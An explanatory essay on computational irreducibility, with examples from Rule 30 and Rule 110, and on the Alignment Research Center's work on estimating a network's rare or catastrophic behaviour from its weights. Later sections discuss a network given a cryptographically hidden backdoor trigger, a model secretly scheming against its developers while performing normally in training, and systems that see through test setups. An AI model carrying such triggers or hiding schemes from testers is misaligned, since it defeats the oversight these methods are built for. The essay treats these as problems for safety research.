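Other parts of the pattern do have a shortcut, such as the diagonal lines of cells parallel to the right-hand edge. Each cell on such a line is the previous cell on that line ⊕ a value that depends only on the next two lines toward the edge. If those two lines repeat every $p$ rows, this one must repeat every $p$ or $2p$ rows. The edge is always black, so every line repeats, with a period that is a power of two. The independent project Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30* gives the period of the 54th line as 4,194,304 rows. Anyone who tabulated one period could look up that line's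 colour in row $10^{15}$. But the centre column is $t$ places from the edge in row $t$, so it soon reaches lines whose periods are too long to tabulate.

### The Rule 30 prizes

Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, turned the centre column into three mathematical problems. Silicon UK's *Stephen Wolfram announces $30,000 in prizes in Rule 30 contest* lists them, with $10,000 for each:

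- Does the column always remain non-periodic?
- Do black and white occur equally often on average?
- Does computing the $n$th cell take at least on the order of $n$ steps?

All three were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler. The billion cells that Wolfram's team had computed looked perfectly random, but no finite number of cells can settle what happens for ever.

In September, Condrey (2026) proved in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* that the centre column never settles on one colour. The proof uses the rule to work out cells from right to left. If the centre cell stays white for ever, its left neighbour must always match its right neighbour, and repeating the argument determines every cell further left. Unless the row is completely white, those cells eventually alternate between black and white for ever, which is impossible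 in a starting row with finitely many black cells. If all the black cells start within $w$ places of the centre, the column can keep its first colour for at most $w+2$ rows. Condrey leaves open whether the column could eventually alternate between the two colours.

*Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) rules out some very simple shortcuts. It uses the first 131,072 cells to show that a finite-state machine needs at least 8,191 states to give the colour of the $n$th cell after reading the binary digits of $n$, lowest first. For the whole Rule 90 pattern, two states are enough if the machine reads the digits of $t$ and $k$ together, because it only has to remember whether any digit of $k$ was 1 where the matching digit of $t$ was 0.

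The third prize problem comes closest to irreducibility but sets a weaker condition. Running Rule 30 as far as the $n$th centre cell takes about $n^2/2$ cell updates, or 500 billion for the millionth. A method that took $n^{1.5}$ steps would need only a billion. That would be an enormous shortcut, but it would not answer the prize question.

### What counts as a shortcut

*Explaining Emergence* (2023) informally defines irreducibility as when "there is no formula that directly gives step n". This definition is hard to apply because it is unclear what counts as going through the earlier steps. Somebody could run Rule 30 with black and white exchanged, then swap the colours back at the end. This would avoid every intermediate row of the original but save no work.

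Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, proposed a definition that deals with such cases. As *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) summarises it, a function $f$ is irreducible if computing $f(n)$ requires following approximately the same path as computing $f(1)$, $f(2)$ and so on up to $f(n)$. The negative follows approximately the same path, because a trivial extra step turns each of its rows into a row of the original. Zwirn and Delahaye proved that if a process is irreducible in this sense, no method can reach its $n$th state faster than simulating it.

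The definition has to cover every $n$, because the fastest program for any single answer just prints that answer. It also has to allow for differences between computers. To check whether a text reads the same backwards, a simple machine with one tape needs a number of steps proportional to the square of the text's length, while a machine with two tapes needs a number proportional to the length. Irreducibility sets a minimum number of steps, but doesn't limit how fast they can be run. A copy of a mind on hardware a thousand times faster than the original could get through a year in under nine hours, so it could predict the original by running ahead of it, provided it received the same inputs.

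### What is proved

Nobody has proved that Rule 30 is irreducible. The firmest results concern prediction methods that would have to work for every program. Suppose a forecaster could predict the answer of any yes-or-no program in much less time than the program takes to run. A programmer could then write a contrary program that runs the forecaster on the contrary program's own code and gives the opposite answer. The contrary program takes only slightly longer than the forecaster, so the forecaster either mispredicts it or is hardly any faster.

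The time hierarchy theorem makes this argument precise. It implies, for example, that some functions can be computed in about $n^2\log^2 n$ steps but not in $n^2$. Zwirn and Delahaye use it to show that nobody can speed up a universal machine, one that can run any program, by more than a factor of about $\log^2 n$. So no general method can skip ahead in every program. The theorem doesn't establish whether a shortcut exists for a particular program such as Rule 30, which nobody designed to be hard to predict.

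More is known about Rule 110, another of the 256 rules. It is universal, so with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved in 2006 that predicting it is P-complete, so any problem with an efficient solution can be translated with little computation into a question about the colour of a cell after a given number of steps.

Simulating a million steps of Rule 110 takes a million rounds, even with a processor for every cell. A drastic shortcut would reduce this to something like the square of the logarithm of the number of steps, or about 400 rounds, with a reasonable number of processors. Predicting Rule 110 is P-complete, so such a shortcut would give one for every problem that has an efficient solution. Most complexity theorists think that is impossible, but this conjecture, written P ≠ NC, is unproven. Even if it is true, some method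 might still predict a million steps of Rule 110 in a thousand rounds.

Two recent results show that a long, unsuccessful search for a shortcut doesn't prove that none exists. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that, for some fixed $c>0$, every method of finding values that make a logical formula with $n$ variables true takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$. In an even simpler example, the standard method for computing the Fourier transform had taken about $N\log N$ operations since the 1960s. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports that OpenAI reduced this to about $N\sqrt{\log N}$ and proved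 that no method built from linear operations can do substantially better.

That second proof may matter more here because it shows that a shortcut has a definite limit. OpenAI proved such a limit for multiplying two $n\times n$ tables of numbers, where the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4. Aaronson had expected any such limit above 2 to be almost as hard to prove as P ≠ NP, and he now thinks a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off. Eight days later, Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he doesn't expect to see one in his lifetime. Such a proof would have to rule out every efficient algorithm, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights. A proof that Rule 30 has no shortcut would have to rule out a similar range of methods.

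### Undecidability, chaos and size

People often confuse irreducibility with undecidability. A question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case, however long it runs. The standard example is whether a program ever stops. If a checker could always tell, a program could run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted, which would make the checker wrong. By contrast, the colour of a Rule 30 cell in row $10^{15}$ is decidable, because anyone with enough time can run the rule and look.

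Rice's theorem extends the result to every property of a program's input-output function that some programs have and others lack. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) says this means we cannot, in general, understand anything about what a program computes. In particular, no method can tell for every pair of programs whether they compute the same function, so there is no universal test of whether a copy is exact.

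But the theorem doesn't cover a network that finishes after a fixed number of steps and accepts a finite set of inputs. In principle, somebody could compare two digit-reading networks by trying every possible image. With 784 pixels and 256 shades of grey, there are about $10^{1888}$ images, which is too many to try in practice. Researchers have also worked out parts of some networks' algorithms by looking inside, so Fortnow goes too far when he says that for the most part we can understand neural networks, like programs in general, only from their inputs and outputs.

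Chaos makes prediction hard because measurements are imprecise. If we start with a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and repeatedly double it and drop any whole part, the result after $n$ steps is the fractional part of $2^nx$. The process isn't irreducible, because this formula gives any step directly. But an error of one part in a billion in $x$ grows until the prediction is useless after about thirty steps. With Rule 30, we know the starting row exactly and can calculate every later row without error, but the calculation is long.

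The size of an output's description doesn't determine how long the output takes to compute. A million random digits have no description much shorter than themselves, but printing them is quick. A program of a few lines can produce the first million cells of Rule 30's centre column, but the direct method takes hundreds of billions of updates. Charles Bennett's logical depth, which Zwirn and Delahaye discuss, captures this difference by measuring how long the shortest program for an output takes to run. Extra processors help with size, because each could simulate a few of a brain's neurons, but they don't help if step 1,000 can't begin until step 999 has finished.

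### One pass or many steps

How much irreducibility matters for a trained neural network depends on how many steps the network takes in sequence. One pass through a network takes a fixed amount of computation, however hard the question. A language model with 70 billion weights performs about 140 billion operations per token, roughly one multiplication and one addition for each weight. Anyone who has the weights can find out what a pass will produce by running it.

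The model then adds the new token to its input and makes another pass, so each token can depend on all the previous ones. A chain of reasoning 10,000 tokens long takes 10,000 passes. More processors can shorten each pass, but a pass can't start until the previous one has produced its token.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, answering in one pass without writing out steps, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits of threshold gates can solve these problems in a fixed number of layers, however long the input. The proof assumes that the precision of the network's numbers grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. They also proved that if the transformer can first write out a number of steps that grows as some power of the input's length, it can solve any problem in P, the class of problems with efficient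 algorithms. This is a gain only if TC⁰ is smaller than P, as most complexity theorists believe.

Suppose somebody rearranges five cups $n$ times, in any way they like each time, and asks for the final order. No transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this in one pass for every $n$, unless the complexity class TC⁰ equals NC¹, which contains it. The task is easy if the model can write down the order of the cups after each rearrangement.

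The cup problem is still reducible, however, because two rearrangements in a row amount to a single one. Combining 1,024 rearrangements in pairs leaves 512, then 256, and after ten rounds only one, which gives the answer. A task may therefore be too long for one pass of a particular network and still have a good shortcut.

Nobody knows how to merge steps like this for Rule 110. A transformer with enough written steps can run Rule 110, so a method that drastically shortened every transformer's reasoning would also shorten Rule 110, and P would equal NC. This is the best theoretical reason to think that learning where a long chain of reasoning ends might require running it. But it concerns the worst case, and a trained model may write pages about a question whose answer was obvious from the first line.

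An agent that acts in the world is even harder to predict, because each action changes what it sees next. A forecaster has to simulate the agent's surroundings as well as its algorithm, or find a shortcut for predicting both.

The same distinction applies to brains. Wolfram says in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* that neurons respond within a few milliseconds. At five milliseconds each, a half-second decision leaves time for about 100 responses in a row, and an hour of thinking for 720,000. In his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*, he suspected that trains of thought often follow definite rules but are irreducible, and that this is why human behaviour seems free of obvious laws.

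This is a suspicion, and Wolfram's later essay gives some reasons to doubt it. People can hold only about five to seven items in working memory, which he gives as one reason they generally can't run programs in their heads. They can run them on paper, though. Someone could decide whether to go out by working out the centre cell of row 100 of Rule 30, which takes about 5,000 updates, and going out only if the cell is black. If Rule 30 has no shortcut, the only reliable way to predict the person's choice is to do the same calculation. This shows that a mind can behave irreducibly, but people rarely make decisions this way.

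### Predictions that leave out detail

The main limit on Wolfram's argument is that we seldom need to know everything about a system's future. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested how much this helps with cellular automata. They grouped the cells into blocks, assigned each block to one of a smaller number of categories, and looked for a simpler automaton that would predict the categories. If $f_A$ is one step of the original, $f_B$ one step of the simpler automaton and $C$ the translation into categories, the requirement is

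$$C\!\left(f_A^{\,T\cdot t}\,a\right)=f_B^{\,t}\,C(a)$$

for every starting row $a$ and every $t$. Running the original for $T\cdot t$ steps and then discarding the detail must give the same result as discarding the detail first and running the simpler automaton for $t$ steps.

Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its cells into blocks of three and recorded only whether each block was completely black. Checking the eight cases of the rule shows that three black cells in a row can come only from five black cells in the row above, and therefore from nine black cells three rows earlier. So a block will be completely black three rows later only if it and both its neighbours are completely black now. The blocks therefore follow Rule 128, which is trivial to predict. A solid stretch of 100 black blocks loses one from each end every three rows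 and is gone after 150 rows, regardless of the cells around it.

They coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. Of the other 16, 12 were Rules 30, 45 and 106 and versions of them with the colours or directions swapped. The remaining four were Rule 154 and its equivalents, which behave simply. They don't know whether these 16 are special or whether a search with larger blocks would have succeeded.

The total of 240 overstates the result, because many of those rules were easy to predict anyway and some of the coarse-grainings predict almost nothing. Rule 110, the only one of the 256 that Israeli and Goldenfeld regarded as proven irreducible, can be coarse-grained to a rule that turns every cell white after one step. But this predicts only that the pattern 01010 will never appear after the starting state. The study proves that an irreducible system can have predictable features, but doesn't show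 that these are usually the features people care about.

It also distinguishes between two ways of discarding detail. Sometimes the detail has no effect on anything later, so a copy could leave it out and still behave identically. In other cases it does affect the future, but never enough to change the categories. A forecast of those categories can then ignore the detail, but a copy without it would differ from the original in everything else.

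Even Rule 30 allows exact predictions about averages. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) shows that if a fair coin decides each cell's colour in the starting row, every later cell has a probability of exactly one half of being black. For any stretch of a new row, once the two rightmost cells of the old stretch that produced it are chosen, the rule determines the rest, one at a time towards the left. Every possible stretch therefore has exactly four predecessors, so all stretches of the same length are equally likely. This result doesn't help predict the rows that follow from a single black cell.

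Wolfram calls predictable features like these "pockets of computational reducibility", and argues that every irreducible system has infinitely many. In his view, brains work by using them. A brain receives signals from millions of sensors but has to choose what to do only a few times a second, so it concentrates on the features of the world that let it look ahead. If so, we should often be able to predict a person's behaviour from the same features. For example, we can predict that somebody will step out of the way of a bus without knowing what each of her neurons is doing. But having infinitely many pockets doesn't guarantee that one of them includes what we want to predict, as Rule 30's centre column shows.

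### What this means for copies

Irreducibility doesn't prevent anyone from making or running a copy. The first five rows of Rule 30 in the table above contain all eight cases of the rule, so a reader who had never seen it could work it out and write a program that reproduces the pattern indefinitely. The reader still couldn't say what colour the centre cell will be in row $10^{15}$. Analysis is easier than prediction in this example, which is the reverse of what Braitenberg and Dennett would lead us to expect.

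Checking a copy of an algorithm may require running it for a long time. Suppose a copy of Rule 30 follows the rule perfectly but has one wrong cell in its starting row, a million places to the left of the centre. Condrey proves that a difference on the left always travels right by one cell per row, so the two centre columns will match from row 0 to row 999,999 and differ in row 1,000,000. Someone comparing the columns without knowing about the error would have to run the copy for a million rows to find it. A scientist who guesses a brain's algorithm is in a similar position if the mistakes in the guess show up only after long periods of thought or learning.

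Checking for rare failures takes many runs as well as long ones. To be 95% confident that a system fails in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks, testers need about 300,000 tasks in a row without a failure. If each task uses 10,000 tokens, generated at 100 a second, one machine would need almost a year. A thousand machines could finish in about eight hours because the tasks are separate, but they couldn't shorten a single task that runs for a year. To vouch for a copy's behaviour over that year, a developer has to simulate all of it, unless a coarser prediction or a statistical estimate from the weights is good enough.

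Designers of new minds face the same difficulty and start with less evidence, because a new mind has no history until somebody runs it. A person being copied has already lived through thousands of ordinary days, and if the copy is accurate, that history is evidence of how the copy will behave.

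## Estimating a network's behaviour without running it

Even when running a network is the fastest way to find any single output, there may be a faster way to estimate its average behaviour than running it many times. Developers often want an average, such as how often a network answers a kind of question correctly or does something dangerous. They usually estimate this by running the network on many random inputs and counting the results. A mechanistic estimate of the same average is calculated from the network's weights, without running it on sample inputs.

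The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates how much work this could save. Suppose a network causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of all three is $10^{-18}$, so a tester would need about $10^{18}$ random inputs to see one catastrophe. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with roughly three million inputs in total, and multiply the results. The centre, an AI safety nonprofit, wants to do this for advanced AI because a highly intelligent system may not fall for the situations that testers set up to tempt it, as Hilton, Christiano and Wu point out in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026).

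### The matching sampling principle

If a tester averages the outputs of $1/\varepsilon^2$ random runs, the squared error is typically $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the output. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ this takes 10,000 runs. The centre conjectures that a calculation from the weights can always do at least as well in the same time, provided it has the right explanation of the network. It calls this the matching sampling principle.

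In the semi-formal version, $M$ is the network's design, $\theta$ is its weights, and the network receives a context $c$ and a random input $x$. According to the principle, every design has an estimator $G$, and every setting of the weights has an explanation $\pi$ whose length is at most a constant times that of $\theta$. For every $\varepsilon$, $G$ takes no longer than about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network, and

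$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big]$$

The context is there so that the explanation can't simply include the answer. That would be possible if there were only one average to estimate, but with 100 bits of context there are $2^{100}$ averages, far too many to list.

$G$ also has to be mechanistic, which nobody has defined formally. The centre's working rule is never to assume that behaviour you haven't seen resembles behaviour you have. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network with $n$-bit inputs has an average output of 0, but it outputs 1 on all of the hundred inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimator would correct its figure only for those hundred inputs, and return $100/2^n$. This looks perverse, but the centre expects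 that if the network does always output 1, there is a short explanation for it, and the estimator would return 1 once it had that explanation.

Some facts about a network have no explanation beyond chance. A network might ignore all but ten of its input bits and happen to output 1 for 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those ten. The estimator can learn from the explanation which bits matter, but it still has to check the combinations. If it has time for only 512 of them, it will do only slightly better than sampling. The principle is therefore only that the estimator can match sampling, although the centre expects much larger gains on trained networks, which have more structure. The principle doesn't conflict with computational irreducibility, because it allows the estimator as much time as running the network would take.

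Under this definition, the explanation of a network with seven billion weights could itself have billions of entries. The centre expects people to find such explanations as incomprehensible as the network, and an algorithm would process them instead. This is a big departure from the search for circuits, which aims for an account that a person can follow. Nobody would need to understand the network, but the explanation would be less useful to somebody who wants to rewrite a mind's algorithm for new hardware, because they might learn how often the mind does something without learning how to build another that does it.

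### Passing a distribution through a network

In May 2026 the centre published a method that is more efficient than sampling for one kind of network. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied ordinary layered networks with random weights, as they are before training. Given the weights of one such network, the task is to estimate its average output when the inputs are independent random numbers from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve).

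The method describes the distribution of the signals at each layer by its cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. A third-order cumulant of a single signal measures how lopsided its distribution is, and one of three signals measures how they vary together in ways that no pair of them shows. For a Gaussian distribution, every cumulant above the second order is zero, so these higher cumulants measure how far the signals are from Gaussian.

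The procedure, called cumulant propagation, has four steps:

1. Choose the highest order of cumulant to track, $K$, and start with the inputs, which have a variance of 1 and no other non-zero cumulants.
2. Pass the cumulants through a layer's weights. This step is exact, because the cumulants of a weighted sum follow from those of its parts.
3. Pass them through the activation function, using a series of polynomials called a Hermite expansion. This step is approximate, because the method cuts the series short and ignores cumulants above order $K$.
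4. Repeat for each layer, and read off the average at the output.

We can do the first layer of a tiny network by hand. Let the inputs be $x_1$ and $x_2$, and let two units receive the totals

$$z_1=x_1,\qquad z_2=0.6x_1+0.8x_2$$

Both totals have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, since $0.6^2+0.8^2=1$, and their covariance is 0.6. Each unit then applies a ReLU, giving $h_1$ and $h_2$. The average of a ReLU over this bell curve is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.399$. Its variance is $\tfrac12-\tfrac1{2\pi}\approx0.341$. For two totals with variance 1 and covariance $\rho$, the Hermite expansion gives

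$$\mathrm{Cov}[h_1,h_2]=\frac{\rho}{4}+\frac{\rho^2}{4\pi}+\frac{\rho^4}{48\pi}+\dots$$

With $\rho=0.6$, these three terms are 0.1500, 0.0286 and 0.0009. They add up to 0.1795, and the exact answer is 0.1796. If the network ended here with the output $2h_1-h_2$, its average would be 0.399, and calculating it would require no approximation.

Estimates become less accurate in the second layer because $h_1$ and $h_2$ are no longer Gaussian. Suppose a unit there receives $u=h_1-h_2$ and applies another ReLU. The mean of $u$ is 0 and its variance is about $0.341+0.341-2\times0.180=0.322$. Treating $u$ as Gaussian gives an estimated average output of $0.399\times\sqrt{0.322}\approx0.227$, but the true average is 0.178. The estimate is too high because $u$ is exactly zero about 35% of the time, whenever $z_1$ and $z_2$ are both negative, while a Gaussian variable is almost never exactly zero. The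 third cumulant of $u$ is zero by symmetry, but including the fourth lowers the estimate to 0.206.

Wide networks are much easier. Each total is a sum of hundreds of small contributions, which makes it nearly Gaussian, and most covariances are small. In a network 256 units wide, a typical $\rho$ between two units is about 1/16, so dropping everything after the second term of the series causes an error of about one part in ten million. But a unit's covariance with itself doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. For $\rho=1$, the first two terms give 0.330 instead of 0.341. Wu and colleagues therefore separately handle terms that involve the same unit more than once. When they left out this correction and a related one, widening the network no longer reduced the error.

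### Accuracy and cost

Wu and colleagues proved that, for a network of width $n$ and a fixed number of layers, the squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n^K$. To reach a squared error of $\varepsilon^2$, random sampling takes on the order of $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ operations, while the best version of their method takes on the order of $n/\varepsilon^2$. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, and the speed-up applies only when the target squared error is at most about $1/n^2$.

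The method's main weakness is that its error can grow quickly with depth. The squared error is conjectured to be at most proportional to $(L/n)^K$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers, so at $K=3$ doubling the depth could multiply it by eight. Tracking higher orders also takes much more memory. A full table of third-order cumulants for 256 units has 17 million entries, and a fourth-order table has 4.3 billion, although a more compact form reduces this by a factor of about $n$.

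They tested the method on ReLU networks 256 units wide, using 17 billion random inputs to find the true averages. For the same computation, the best versions beat random sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10–100 with four. With eight, versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which uses evenly spread inputs instead of random ones, improved on sampling by a factor of only 1–10.

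These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the method often took longer to run than sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes this to code that nobody had seriously tried to optimise for the hardware.

Wu and colleagues also used this calculation to train one network to copy another without running either on any inputs. The student was 8 units wide and the teacher, which had random weights, was 16. They adjusted the student's weights to reduce the calculated average difference between the two networks' outputs. This method was slightly less efficient than ordinary distillation, perhaps because its guarantees apply only to random weights and training had changed the student's weights.

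### One in a billion

Random sampling is a poor way to estimate the probability of very rare outputs. Suppose a system does something disastrous on one input in a billion, which would be about once a day if it handled a billion requests a day. A tester who tries a million random inputs has a 99.9% chance of never seeing the disaster, and would then estimate its probability as zero. If it occurred once, the estimate would be one in a million, which is a thousand times too high. To get a typical error of 10%, the tester needs to see the disaster about 100 times, which takes about 100 billion runs, or more than three years at a thousand runs a second.

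Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied this problem in 2025 with small transformer language models. They estimated how often, across a defined distribution of prompts, a model's top choice for the next token would be one particular, very unlikely token. One of their methods, importance sampling, searches for prompts that produce the rare token, tries them more often than they would naturally occur, and reduces the weight of each one in proportion. Another, activation extrapolation, runs the model on ordinary prompts, fits a smooth distribution to its scores, and extends that distribution to values too rare to observe.

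Importance sampling did best, and both methods beat plain sampling. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* describes these results as background to the matching sampling principle. Importance sampling depends on finding inputs that lead towards the rare output, so if the trigger is a secret password, a search may never get close.

Cumulant propagation doesn't need to find such inputs. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation in a four-layer network with a threshold that outputs 1 only when a unit's total is above 3, so that the average output is the probability of a rare event. They gave their method about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. With that much computation, sampling is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than one in 5,695. Their method's relative error was below 30% for probabilities of about two in a million. It beat every alternative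 they tried for probabilities down to about two in a hundred million, but failed at one in a billion.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

The programme depends on the idea that surprising regularities have explanations. If some behaviour is very improbable according to a rough calculation but happens anyway, some structure should explain it. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* calls this the No-Coincidence Principle. In 2025 the centre proposed a precise version, the computational no-coincidence conjecture, which concerns reversible circuits, meaning circuits whose input you can always work out from the output.

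A reversible circuit with $3n$ wires, each carrying a 0 or a 1, has property P if no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros. In a random circuit, each of the $2^{2n}$ inputs ending in $n$ zeros has a chance of about $2^{-n}$ of giving an output that also ends in $n$ zeros. We therefore expect about $2^n$ of them to do so, and the chance that none does is roughly $e^{-2^n}$.

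For $n=20$, that probability is about $10^{-455{,}000}$. If each gate acts on three of the 60 wires, there are only about $10^{91{,}000}$ ways to build a circuit from 10,000 gates, so we shouldn't expect even one of them to have property P by luck. But some have it for a reason. For example, a circuit that only flips the last wire has property P because it turns every final 0 into a 1.

The conjecture is that there is an efficient checker that accepts some reasonably short explanation for every circuit with property P, but accepts no explanation for at least 99% of random circuits. "Efficient" and "reasonably short" mean that the checking time and the explanation's length grow no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size. The checker only has to detect some structure that every circuit with property P has and that random circuits almost always lack. It doesn't have to prove that a circuit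 has the property.

To refute the conjecture, somebody would have to show that every efficient checker fails, either by rejecting all short explanations for some circuit with property P or by accepting one for more than 1% of random circuits. A single circuit that nobody could explain wouldn't be enough, because a better checker might accept an explanation for it. Refuting the conjecture outright would also prove that the complexity classes P and NP differ, because if they were equal, a checker could test for property P directly, without an explanation. A refutation in the near future would therefore probably rest on an unproved assumption, such as one from cryptography. John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson have proposed a version of the conjecture that uses wide random neural networks in place of circuits.

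### Explanations that nobody can find

Even if every network has an explanation, it may be impossible to find by studying the finished weights. Suppose a program stores a 256-bit number $y$ and misbehaves only if its input $x$ satisfies $G(x)=y$, where $G$ is a pseudorandom generator that turns 128 random bits into 256. If $y$ is truly random, there is almost certainly no such input and the program is safe. If somebody made $y$ by applying $G$ to a secret $s$, the program misbehaves when it receives $s$. Someone who reads every line of the program still can't tell which kind it is, because no efficient test can distinguish the generator's output from random bits.

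A neural network could carry out the same check. This doesn't contradict the matching sampling principle, because a sampler would also miss the trigger, and $s$ is a short explanation. But it shows that white-box access is sometimes not enough to rule out a dangerous response. The Alignment Research Center raises the same worry more generally. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, meaning that a program can be scrambled so that its code reveals as little as possible about how it works. If somebody scrambled a network's weights this way, the centre accepts that standard analysis of the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case.

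Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce a perfect lock of this kind, because it improves a network through small changes, and a response to one input in $2^{128}$ would almost never affect the results. But someone could insert such a lock on purpose.

### Following a network through training

A more common difficulty is that training can create patterns that low-order cumulants miss. Suppose 20 units each output +1 or −1 with equal probability, but training has made their product always +1. Any 19 of them look like independent coin flips. If a later part of the network multiplies all 20 together, the result is always 1, but an estimator that tracks only lower-order cumulants predicts an average of 0. A layer of 256 units has about $3\times10^{29}$ groups of 20, so the estimator can't check them all and would need advice about which group to check.

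The centre plans to collect this advice during training, in a process it compares to a proof by induction. The base case is a network with random weights, and the inductive step is a way to update the advice each time training adjusts the weights. In the version of the matching sampling principle it calls "train and explain", an explaining algorithm is given the whole training process, including its random choices, and runs for at most a constant multiple of the training time. The estimator would then use the advice to calculate how often the finished network does something catastrophic, and developers would train the network to reduce that figure, possibly without ever needing to see an example of the catastrophe.

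This is a reasonable answer to the problem of hidden structure, at least when the structure develops during training. Someone who watches a locksmith set the combination doesn't have to work it out from the finished lock. But the approach requires access to the whole training process, and nobody has that for a brain. A neuroscientist given a finished brain faces a problem that the centre itself considers hopeless in the worst case.

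The Alignment Research Center suggests that the advice could describe the trained weights as a typical random draw from some more structured distribution, which would make a trained network more like the random networks the center can already handle. It acknowledges that this doesn't quite work as stated. In 2025 it also reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the second set of weights. Its other successes involve no training. They include the estimators for random logical formulas and similar problems that Hilton, Robinson and colleagues describe in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026). Hilton and colleagues say that good white-box estimates are hard to design even for tiny trained networks.

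It is also unclear what the advice would cover. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critique by a former researcher at the centre, considers a model that is secretly scheming against its developers. The scheme may not affect the model's performance in training. An explanation of limited size would still have to include it, while leaving out countless other things that don't affect performance either, and the critique finds no way to do this. The centre replies that the advice should also include whatever the model learns, so an estimator would know any fact that the model's plan relied on. This is a goal for the method, and the centre admits that it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice.

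### Results from the second half of 2026

In June 2026 the centre and AIcrowd, a company that runs programming contests, invited outsiders to improve on the centre's estimates for random networks. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, within a fixed limit on the amount of arithmetic. The first phase used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the best methods tended to be variations of sampling.

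*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (2026), a survey by the participant jamesrahenry, relies on the contestants' own measurements and was compiled with help from a language model. Many of the strongest entries ran the network on about 66,000 evenly spaced inputs. One team improved cumulant propagation by adding a compressed summary of the fourth-order cumulants, which cut the error at the last layer by 77% compared with stopping at the third order. Its error was still about eight times that of the evenly spaced inputs.

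This shows that the existing method fails on networks that are deep for their width, even when their weights are completely random. The result is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees an advantage only when the network is wide enough for its depth. For the second phase, which closed on 17 October, the organisers switched to networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep to make cumulant methods more competitive. These networks have the same ratio of depth to width as the four-layer networks on which Wu and colleagues beat sampling, but AIcrowd still expected depth to be a challenge.

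On 4 December the centre reported a setback to a stronger conjecture, that some mechanistic estimator is slightly better than random sampling in every case. After $t$ runs, the squared error of sampling is proportional to $1/t$, so the sum of these errors over all $t$ grows without limit, as $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$ does. Under the conjecture, some mechanistic estimator always keeps the corresponding sum finite. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, found estimators that do this for several problems, including random logical formulas. But an internal OpenAI model then found a counterexample, and they checked it with the proof assistant Lean. The counterexample disproves a closely related conjecture and makes the main one very likely false.

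The stronger conjecture mattered because it might have replaced the undefined word "mechanistic" with a purely formal test, and AI systems could then have searched for estimators that passed it. The counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, and Hilton and colleagues consider it only a small piece of evidence against the principle. They are more critical of their decision to spend about a person-year on the problem, because they now think they should have foreseen that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving it for them.

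## The arguments over which route is easier

Someone copying a brain knows that the result can work because the original does, an assurance that an engineer starting from scratch lacks. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) points out that people can also measure their progress towards a copy. They can estimate the scanning resolution and computing power they need, then compare both with existing equipment. In 2008, nobody had a clear measure of how far artificial intelligence was from success.

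Both advantages depend on knowing which of a brain's properties a copy needs. If there are only a few, copying might take a lot of labour but little insight. But if identifying them requires knowing what each circuit is for, copying starts to resemble reverse engineering.

### Brains as signal processors

The economist Robin Hanson argues for a short list in *The Age of Em*, a book about a society of brain emulations. Byrnes quotes the passage at length in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

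1. A brain's main job is to turn incoming signals and its present state into a new state and outgoing signals.
2. Evolution shaped it to do this robustly and efficiently. The physical variables that carry signals should therefore be fairly isolated from the far more numerous ones that don't.
3. Brain cells are small and have limited complexity, so scientists will eventually learn how they encode, change and transmit signals. Hanson allows a thousand years at most.
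4. The signal processing of a brain is the sum of what its cells do, so a computer that emulates every cell emulates the brain.

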